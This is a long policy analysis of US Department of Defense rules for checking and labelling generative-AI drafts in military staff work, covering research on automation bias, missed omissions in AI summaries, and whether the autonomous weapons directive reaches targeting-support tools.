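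The Joint Staff's ordinary procedure for approving papers probably matters more. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Instructions*, an index of current rules, lists CJCSI 5711.01E, which has governed how the Joint Staff develops, coordinates and approves its papers since January 2025. During coordination, other offices comment on a paper before a senior officer approves it, so several people may read an AI-written draft. But they read it as they would any other paper and may not know which figures came from a chatbot.

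The Joint Staff has also looked for suitable uses of generative AI. Its chief information officer, Lt. Gen. Todd Isaacson, said in Federal News Network's *DoD's Joint Staff GenAI sprint lays out 8 internal use cases* that a review team was completing recommendations for the leadership after a short trial. A list of uses could help officers see where a chatbot is useful, but it would not be enough to establish who checks the result.

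### The stricter rule for public affairs

The Department of Defense has set out a full review procedure for one kind of staff work, writing for the public. Under Instruction 5400.19, issued on 28 July 2025, a press office must have an oversight plan before it uses generative AI to write anything for the public. The plan must cover who will review the output and verify that it is appropriate to release.

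The instruction also suggests that reviewers check whether the text attributes statements to the right people, whether it reflects sources generally considered authoritative, and whether newer information has proved it wrong or outdated. The office may not release output that it cannot verify as appropriate for release. Neither the Army nor the Marine Corps guidance has an equivalent rule for a figure that a planner cannot verify.

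If a chatbot created content central to a product, the office must include a notice disclosing the AI use. If the chatbot only edited the text, for example to improve the flow, DoD recommends a notice but requires one only where readers might otherwise misunderstand or where the product carries a person's byline. The notice must state the purpose or extent of the AI use and that DoD personnel reviewed the result. The Army and Marine Corps guidance does not distinguish between creating and editing, and its labelling provisions cover any document written even partly with AI.

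Components can write their own versions of these procedures, which may be stricter than DoD's but not looser. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guiding Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already set rules for the service's communication staff. According to Semper Admin Portal's *AI Ethical Use*, those rules require human oversight, and the caption and metadata must note any AI use.

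For internal work, a press officer needs only a "strong justification" that the output will contribute to the public affairs mission. If the headquarters on the river uses a chatbot for a press release about its exercise, a designated person must verify the text before release, but the instruction does not apply when the headquarters uses the same chatbot for the defence plan.

This makes some sense. DoD cannot take back a false press release once newspapers have printed it, whereas a commander can question a plan before approving it. But a commander can only question what looks doubtful, and an error in a plan can do more harm than an error in a press release.

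### Which rules are still in force

The Army guidance and NAVMC 5239.1 each remain in effect until the service that issued it supersedes it, rescinds it or incorporates it into other policy. Neither service appears to have done so. The Marine Corps still lists NAVMC 5239.1 in its publications library, and Marine Corps University cited it as current guidance in June 2026. Both services are supposed to review their guidance by 1 October each year, but neither seems to have published a revision.

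Marine Corps Order 5231.4, *Marine Corps Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the guidance in NAVMC 5239.1 are both in force and cover different subjects. The order dates from 11 March 2024, before the guidance, and cancelled an earlier order, MCO 5231.3. It sets up the offices and working groups that govern data and AI, and directs the commanders of the service's operating forces to use "responsible AI" at the operational and tactical levels. It does not require chatbot users to verify or label anything.

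The status of the Navy's September 2023 guidance is less clear. NAVMC 5239.1 marks it as superseded in a list of references and uses definitions from later Department of the Navy guidance. But the U.S. Marine Corps cited the 2023 document in its January 2026 GenAI.mil message. That message replaced MARADMIN 496/24, an October 2024 notice about the language models then available to Marines.

The table compares the duties. "User" means the person who works with the chatbot.

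| Rule | Who checks | What, and against which source | Before which step | Must someone tell the commander that AI was used? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD interim guidance, October 2023 | User, as advice only | Output; no particular source in DoD's public summary | Not specified in the public summary | No; DoD encourages labels | Apparently in force |
| Army guidance, June 2024 | User, who "should" | All output; no source named | Use | No; the author should label the document | In force |
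| NAVMC 5239.1, December 2024 | User, who "should" | All output; no source named | Use | No; the author is responsible for a label | In force |
| Marine message on GenAI.mil, January 2026 | User, who is responsible for it | Any GenAI.mil output; no source named | Official use | No | In force; replaced MARADMIN 496/24 |
| Marine Corps Order 5231.4, March 2024 | Nobody in particular | No duty to check output | None | No | In force; replaced MCO 5231.3 |
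| Marine Corps University policy, June 2026 | University staff | All AI content, against institutional and service doctrine and policy | Not specified | No; students and faculty must disclose AI use in academic work | In force; replaced a policy of October 2023 |
| Air Force and Space Force | User, under the DoD minimum | As in the DoD interim guidance | As in the DoD interim guidance | Not under the DoD minimum | Air Force guidance may add duties |
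| Joint Staff procedure, CJCSI 5711.01E | Offices that coordinate on a paper | The whole paper, whoever or whatever drafted it | Approval | It is a general procedure, not a rule on AI | In force |
| DoD Instruction 5400.19, July 2025 | The reviewer in the office's plan | Output for the public; authoritative and current sources suggested | Public release | No; the notice is for the public | In force, for public affairs only |

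### Three courses of action by morning

Suppose a Marine major's headquarters is practising the defence of a river line. At 21:00 the commander asks for three courses of action by 07:00. The order and the staff's estimates are CUI, so the major removes any personal data and uploads the documents to GenAI.mil. By 22:00 the major has drafts of a defence on the near bank, a defence in depth and a mobile defence.

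The next table shows the duties that apply to this draft, and what would change if the headquarters belonged to another part of DoD.

| Rules | Major | Chief of staff | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | Must verify the output before official use, label the document and answer for the plans | No duty specific to the draft | The command must identify its users, keep track of its AI tools and ensure that people use a suitable risk framework |
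| Army | Answers for accepting the output and for the plans; should verify and label | No duty specific to the draft | The command must identify its users and should do the rest |
| Air Force and Space Force, under the DoD minimum | Answers for the results; DoD advises checking and encourages a label | Answers for any decision reached with the chatbot's help | Answers for any decision reached with the chatbot's help |
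| Joint Staff | Follows the normal procedure for coordinating papers | Follows the same procedure | The approving official decides on the finished paper |
| DoD Instruction 5400.19 | None, because the plan is not public affairs work | None | None |

The chief of staff directs the staff's work and would normally see the plans before the commander does. But the Army and Marine Corps guidance assigns duties to users, developers, data officials and commands, and a chief who only reads the major's document is not a user. The commander may delegate some of the command's duties to the chief, but these cover how the headquarters manages its tools and do not include checking the bridge data.

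The rules also don't require commanders to ask how their staff produced the options they are given. Both services' guidance makes "system users" responsible for decisions they make with a chatbot's help, but a commander who chooses between three plans on paper has not used the chatbot in that sense. The commander is still responsible for the decision, both as commander and under DoD's AI ethical principles.

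The commander may therefore not know that a chatbot wrote the three plans. The major is responsible for labelling the document, but the guidance does not prescribe the label's wording or position. "Prepared with the assistance of generative AI" at the foot of the last page would arguably be enough, even though it does not show whether the chatbot corrected the grammar or devised all three plans. If the major briefs the commander aloud without handing over the document, no rule requires the major to mention the chatbot.

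None of the rules requires any of the following for the major's plans:

- a second person to review the chatbot's output
- a minimum time for the review
- an independent estimate of the important figures
- a written record of what the major checked
- a course of action that officers developed without AI

The rules set no minimum time for review, which matters most on a night like this. If each of the three plans contains 60 checkable details, such as distances, load limits and unit names, the major has 180 to check. At two minutes each, that takes six hours, until 04:00. A major who wants to sleep might spend only one hour, or 20 seconds per detail. Either way, the major could say that the output had been verified, and the rules give the chief of staff no standard for telling the six-hour check from the one-hour check.

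An independent estimate would catch a different sort of error. Another officer could use the map to estimate how long the reserve needs to reach the river, without first seeing the chatbot's answer. If the officer gets 90 minutes and the chatbot gave 40, the staff knows it must look again. Such estimates might take an hour for each plan, so the staff could limit them to the two or three figures on which the choice depends.

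DoD has reasons not to require such steps every time. Much of the use is routine, and a second review of every shortened email would take more time than the tool saves. The AI rules also do not exempt AI drafts from ordinary staff procedure, so they hold the major to no lower standard than an officer who drafts by hand. Planning doctrine still calls for the staff to test whether each course of action is feasible and acceptable.

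That argument is convincing for emails but weaker for courses of action. An officer who writes a plan by hand has to work out the route and the timing. A chatbot can supply a finished plan before anyone has done that thinking, so a review that is adequate for an officer's plan may be too light for a chatbot's. Doctrine also lets commanders shorten the planning process when time is limited, which is when an overnight draft from a chatbot is most attractive.

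A commander can close much of this gap with a local order, for example one requiring the engineer and logistics sections to sign for the figures in any AI-drafted course of action before it goes forward. Both services discourage commands from banning generative AI but encourage them to set up their own governance, so such an order would fit their guidance. It would also give the chief of staff a specific requirement to enforce.

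### How staffs use the tools in practice

Semper Admin Portal, the plain-language guide for Marines, lists typical uses of GenAI.mil: drafting memoranda, briefings and award citations, summarising and comparing long documents, and generating counterarguments. It also lists common errors, such as treating the output as authoritative, which lets mistakes spread into official products. To prevent this, the guide recommends verifying every fact, citation and figure independently. This advice is more specific than anything in the service's own guidance, but it is not an order. The guide gives no figures on how often the errors happen.

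The Marine Corps has responded partly with training. In May 2026 it announced in a message, *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course*, that a basic AI course was now compulsory. A course can teach officers that chatbots invent figures, but they will have no more time than before to check the figures.

The officers who write Army doctrine at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, also use generative AI. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a custom tool that finds historical examples for their manuals. One of those involved told DefenseScoop that they treat AI "like a resourceful and motivated young officer" who may not know everything. The comparison is a sensible guide to how much supervision the tool needs, but it is less useful for predicting mistakes, because a young officer who does not know the date of a battle will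 usually admit it, while a chatbot may make one up. Careful review is especially important for doctrine because other staffs check their own work against it.

The Army has also restricted some tools centrally. *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had banned early government language models because they lacked features of its newer Enterprise LLM Workspace. The Army thus discourages its commands from banning generative AI but can still remove particular products itself.

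The most prominent example from DoD headquarters is the use of AI to draft reports to Congress, which *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described in June. Emil Michael gave the example of a report that took five hours instead of 200. If each of the roughly 1,400 reports a year saved that much time, the total would be 273,000 hours, or the work of about 150 full-time employees. Many reports are probably shorter than his example, so the real saving would be smaller.

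It is not clear how much of the five hours was spent on checking. If a report contained 150 facts and each took two minutes to verify, checking alone would fill all five hours. Either this report had fewer facts to check, or someone checked them faster, or other officials checked them later, in hours Michael did not count.

The rules do not settle which of these should happen. A report to Congress is not normally a public affairs product, so Instruction 5400.19 does not require a designated reviewer or a notice about AI. The drafter is accountable for the text, and the officials who coordinate and sign the report can send it back. If a press office used GenAI.mil to write a news release about the report, the release would need a designated reviewer and, because the chatbot created the main content, a notice to the public about AI.

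## Whether human review catches a chatbot's errors

The duty to verify protects a commander only if officers catch the chatbot's mistakes. In experiments, people who check AI advice catch some mistakes but accept many wrong answers and overlook much of what the AI left out.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice, as when a planner copies a chatbot's wrong travel time into an order. It can also lead to an error of omission, which means failing to act because the machine didn't flag a problem. For example, if the chatbot's list of risks leaves out a bridge too weak for tanks, the planner may never look at that bridge.

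People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

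### What cadets and soldiers do with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more.

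In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. After adjustment for differences such as AI background and skill at the task, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials.

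The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the experiment could not prove this, partly because the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also tested only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

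The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible, but officers who use GenAI.mil have little such information, since DoD does not appear to have published error rates for staff tasks.

A larger military study found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting tool, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool. The gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.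 He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are more reassuring about strikes than about staff advice. They measure willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong recommendation. A strike is also obviously dangerous, while a travel time in an annex looks routine. And the participants knew that a machine had produced the information. A commander who does not know that a chatbot drafted a plan may trust it as if a human officer had written it.

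### What doctors and students do with chatbots' advice

The closest experiments on language models come from medicine, where trained professionals also work from long records under time pressure and are accountable for the result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

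The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three flawed cases accounted for all of it, scores on those cases were an average of 28 points lower. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

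In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

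Physicians who thought that none of the sources the model cited supported its wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, a footnote in a chatbot's draft could make a planner less careful when checking the source matters most.

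People do not necessarily become wary of a chatbot that keeps giving them wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the wrong answer, while others were consistently accurate. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time and the accurate one 67%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

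Staffs often lack such feedback. An officer who asks a chatbot for the enemy's likely reaction may never learn whether the answer was right, because most plans are never carried out. Exercises provide some feedback, but usually on the whole plan rather than each estimate in it.

### Errors a reviewer can look up and errors that are hard to see

A reviewer can catch a wrong date, unit name or load limit by comparing it with the source, and can easily catch a made-up citation by trying to open it. Checking takes time, but these details appear in the text, so the reviewer knows what to check.

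Omissions are harder to find because a missing fact leaves no text to verify (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). Lin and Welch (2026) write in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omissions to be the most frequent failure in AI summaries of medical records. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that the only complete check is to read the patient's whole record, which cancels the time saved. A military staff has the same problem if it uses a chatbot because nobody has time to read twelve estimates.

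In a small test described in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians with access to the source text found 50.4% of the important omissions in AI summaries. When software flagged sentences that the summary might have missed, the clinicians and the flags together covered 79%. But the clinicians themselves found only about 60%, an increase that could be due to chance, and they had about 25 flags to read per review.

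Asking a second chatbot to check the first is a poor substitute for human review. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on clinical notes with one known error each. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers scored the flawed note lower than the correct version in 79% to 94% of cases. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, and guessing would give 50%. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the best method found only 37% of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues think machines are more prone to missing omissions than human reviewers are, which is a reason to keep people involved.

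An option that a chatbot omits is harder to notice than a fact it omits. If its summary of a division's order leaves out a second bridge, a careful reader can catch the omission by comparing the summary with the order. But no document lists every possible way to defend a river, so if the chatbot never proposes a night withdrawal, the staff can't discover the omission by checking a source.

A comparison can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. A chatbot might write three paragraphs on the casualties that a near-bank defence could cause and one line on the supply problems of a defence in depth. An officer who checked each sentence for accuracy would approve the comparison. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that some participants may have changed their decisions because the AI's analysis drew attention to one cue or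 made one bad outcome especially vivid.

A chatbot may also express more confidence than its sources justify. It may write that the enemy will "very likely" cross at the northern ford when the reports support only "possibly". The officer has to weigh the reports again to catch this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

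### How many errors reach the commander

The number of errors that reach the commander is the number the chatbot makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Medical summaries give a rough idea of how many errors a chatbot makes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. At those rates, 2,000 sentences of staff summaries would have about 30 inventions and 70 omissions.

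The table shows how four kinds of review would affect these 100 errors. The catch rates of 50% and 80% for omissions are close to the *CARE* results, and the other rates are assumptions.

| Review | Inventions caught | Omissions caught | Inventions that reach the commander | Omissions that reach the commander | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Check each sentence against its source | 90% | 20% | 3 | 56 | 59 |
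| Also search the sources for missing facts | 90% | 50% | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Also use software that flags possible omissions | 90% | 80% | 3 | 14 | 17 |

A reviewer who checks only the sentences a chatbot wrote could catch 100% of its invented claims instead of 90% and still pass on 56 errors, down from 59. The Army and Marine Corps tell users to verify a chatbot's outputs, but an officer could do so conscientiously without looking for what the outputs leave out.

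Most of these errors would be trivial. If one in twenty could change the choice of plan, about two of the 38 errors in the third row would matter. A second reviewer who caught half the errors the first missed would reduce the 38 to 19. If both reviewers tended to miss the same things, the second would help much less.

### When review works better

People with AI often do better than people without it, but less often do better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that 50 physicians did about equally well with and without a chatbot, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Because a commander cannot leave the decision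 to a chatbot, the gain over an unaided staff matters more here than the comparison with the AI alone.

People working with an AI can outperform it if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw explanations written by a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, which implies a score of about 73%. No other form of help took participants above the model's score.

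Another method is to have a person and an AI answer separately, before either sees the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's advice. Suppose an officer and a chatbot each judge whether a bridge can carry tanks. The officer is right 70% of the time, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

If the officer answers first, then sees the chatbot's advice and responds to it as Chanda's physicians did, there are three ways to end up with the right answer:

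- Both are right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- The officer is right and rejects wrong advice: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.65 ≈ 0.09
- The officer is wrong and accepts right advice: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.64 ≈ 0.15

The staff would get about 80% of answers right, no better than the chatbot alone. If instead a second officer who is also right 70% of the time independently settles each disagreement, the share is 0.56 + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 83%. The second officer would have to review 38% of the questions.

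*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the officers reviewing a chatbot's answer rely on the same outdated bridge survey as the chatbot, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

The other evidence for forming a judgement first is mixed. In the 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also cites a trial in which "cognitive forcing", a technique meant to make people stop and reconsider, failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

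Training seems to help but is not enough. The cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, yet the physicians in Pakistan still lost 14 points after 20 hours of instruction. Long experience also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

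*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and military settings, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. This supports giving reviewers more time, but it doesn't show how many more errors they would catch with the extra time.

### How far the results apply to staffs in 2026

Apparently no one has published an experiment measuring how many planted errors officers catch in staff plans written with a model now on GenAI.mil. The medical results probably apply better to summaries than to recommendations. Officers can check a summary of an estimate against its source, as doctors can with a summary of a patient's record. But unlike most diagnoses, a choice between plans often has no right answer, so bad advice on courses of action may be harder to recognise. However, a plan normally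 passes through several sections before it reaches the commander, so more people have a chance to object.

Newer models make fewer mistakes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, participants using GPT-5.1 changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. With the weakest model tested, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6.6% of cases. Staffs in late 2026 use even stronger models, so error rates from older systems probably overstate how often a chatbot misleads an officer today.

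The share of errors that people catch could fall at the same time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. In the table's third row, reviewers caught 62 of 100 errors and 38 reached the commander. If a better model made only 50 errors but reviewers grew careless and caught fewer than 12 of them, more than 38 would reach the commander.

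DoD could measure how well staff catch chatbot errors during an ordinary exercise. If it planted 40 known errors in chatbot drafts and the staff caught 26, the catch rate would be 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Some of the 40 errors should be omissions, and DoD should correct any that the staff missed before anyone acts on the plan.

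## Whether the autonomous weapons directive reaches decision-support tools

The Department of Defense (DoD) directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), probably does not cover tools that only advise, but this is less certain for tools more closely connected to a weapon. DoD's rules for weapons are its strictest on AI. The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review, and some weapons also need the approval of three senior officials. If it covered decision-support tools, DoD would have to test a targeting tool under realistic conditions before a staff used it, and commanders would depend less on tired officers catching its errors.

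### Scope and exclusions

The directive binds every part of DoD. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The force they apply may be lethal or non-lethal, and kinetic (such as a missile) or non-kinetic (such as jamming). The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
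- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

The directive does not cover an unarmed drone that searches for tanks, even if nobody steers it. Its cyberspace exclusion also exempts software that picks an enemy computer network and attacks it without a person's approval.

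The last exclusion matters most to a staff, but it changes little by itself because the directive covers only weapon systems anyway. It confirms that DoD is using the directive to regulate autonomy only where it forms part of a weapon.

### What it means to select a target

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if its crew chose the tank it flies at.

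Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones and time the shot. The weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator controls the decision to select targets.

DoD defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a model of tank. An operator who orders a weapon to hit the four tanks at the northern ford has selected the targets, but one who orders it to hit any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

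The 2012 directive used "human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, where the 2023 version uses only "operator". But the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so a unit could not make a weapon semi-autonomous by having one AI agent approve another's targets.

### Where a weapon system ends

Both definitions depend on the term "weapon system", which the directive leaves the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms to define. The dictionary has long defined it as a combination of one or more weapons with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency.

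A chatbot on its own does not meet this definition because it includes no weapon. Harder cases depend on what counts as "related equipment". A Patriot air defence battery cannot find an aircraft without its radar, so the radar is part of the weapon system along with the missiles. A howitzer can fire at any grid reference its crew enters, whether it came from a chatbot, a scout or a paper map. By this reasoning, a tool belongs to a weapon system only if the weapon could not work without it.

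Supplying a weapon's targets probably does not make software part of the weapon system. A lawyer could object that every weapon needs targets, so whatever supplies them is required too. But that reading would also cover reconnaissance drones, and the directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms. It would be odd for DoD to exclude a drone that photographs tanks and include the software that sorts its photographs. The objection does show that the dictionary definition was written to describe what a unit needs to operate a weapon, not to settle which connected software counts as part of it.

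### Appropriate levels of human judgment

DoD must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Such a requirement would prohibit every autonomous weapon system, since these by definition engage targets without further intervention, yet the directive sets out how DoD may approve them. People can exercise judgement before the strike. Suppose the brigade on the river launches a munition that will search a 4 by 3 kilometre area for armoured vehicles for 20 minutes. Nobody approves the particular tank it hits. The commander exercises judgement by choosing the weapon, area, time and type of target, after checking that friendly and civilian vehicles are unlikely to be there. If the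 munition cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing.

DoD's public statements have made it less clear what the directive requires. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. DoD may follow that practice, but the directive's 2023 text does not require it. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, was more accurate when he told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

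### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

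At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgement, limits engagements in time and area, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures unlikely. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they need evidence that the system performs well under realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A weapon with AI must also conform to DoD's AI ethical principles.

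Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel

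The second exemption suits weapons such as the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, which has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows for human judgement.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the review and its criteria, so the services must still test weapons and obtain legal reviews, as the directive requires elsewhere.

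Outsiders cannot easily tell how often DoD uses either procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision that would require the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give its reasons and expected duration.

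DoD's own leaders found the review confusing. Some treated the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all, according to Lawfare. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24, partly to add a flowchart and a working group that helps programmes through the process, but imposed no major new limits. A service can ask the working group whether a weapon needs senior approval. The group's task is written for weapon systems, so it may not help when the question is whether a tool is a weapon system.

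### A chatbot that drafts a course of action

The autonomous weapons directive does not apply to a chatbot that proposes a target, because the chatbot is not a weapon and does not control one. For example, a brigade plans officer might ask a chatbot for three ways to hold a river line, and one draft might have the artillery shell the northern ford at 04:00. The officer's duties in using the chatbot come from the rules on data and verification.

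The directive can still apply to the contents of a plan drafted by a chatbot. If the plan calls for an autonomous munition, the combatant commander must ensure that the force uses it consistently with its approval, testing and training. Using a semi-autonomous weapon in an autonomous mode requires specific approval unless an exemption covers the new use. The chatbot may not account for these limits, so a tactically sound plan can still include a weapon use that DoD has not approved.

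### A tool that nominates and ranks targets

Suppose the division gives the brigade a tool that scans drone and satellite images. It detects 10,000 objects, discards most of them and shows the commander a ranked list of 50 proposed targets. The commander approves 12, and the staff passes them to the artillery by the usual procedure.

The nearest real example is the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the think tank CSIS, describes Maven as software built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary made it a programme of record, meaning an established acquisition programme.

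The most natural reading is that the directive does not cover such a tool, because the artillery can fire without it, but the definitions leave some room for doubt. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes cueing and prioritising targets, so DoD recognised that these functions can be part of a weapon. But the definition begins with "a weapon system", and the functions matter only inside one. The directive might therefore cover software in a tank's sights but not the same software on a headquarters server.

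Read alone, the definition of target selection could cover the tool's adding a vehicle to the list, since that might count as "identification" of a target "for engagement". The definition of semi-autonomous systems suggests otherwise, because it treats identifying *potential* targets as support for an operator's decision to select. It is less clear whether that definition covers the ranking, since it mentions prioritising "selected targets" and this tool ranks candidates before anyone has selected them. But its list of functions is open-ended, so the omission is only weak evidence that such ranking falls outside it.

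Less depends on the answer than the debate suggests. If the tool did count, it would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the commander chooses the targets, and it would be exempt from senior review. DoD would still have to:

- test it against adversaries who try to deceive it
- use data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit
- train operators in its limits
- complete a legal review

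The directive's duties would be valuable for targeting tools. DoD may test these tools under its ordinary acquisition rules, but the directive's tests are specifically meant to prevent the use of force against the wrong people or objects.

The war with Iran shows why critics want more checks. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared many targets weeks earlier. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that such targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

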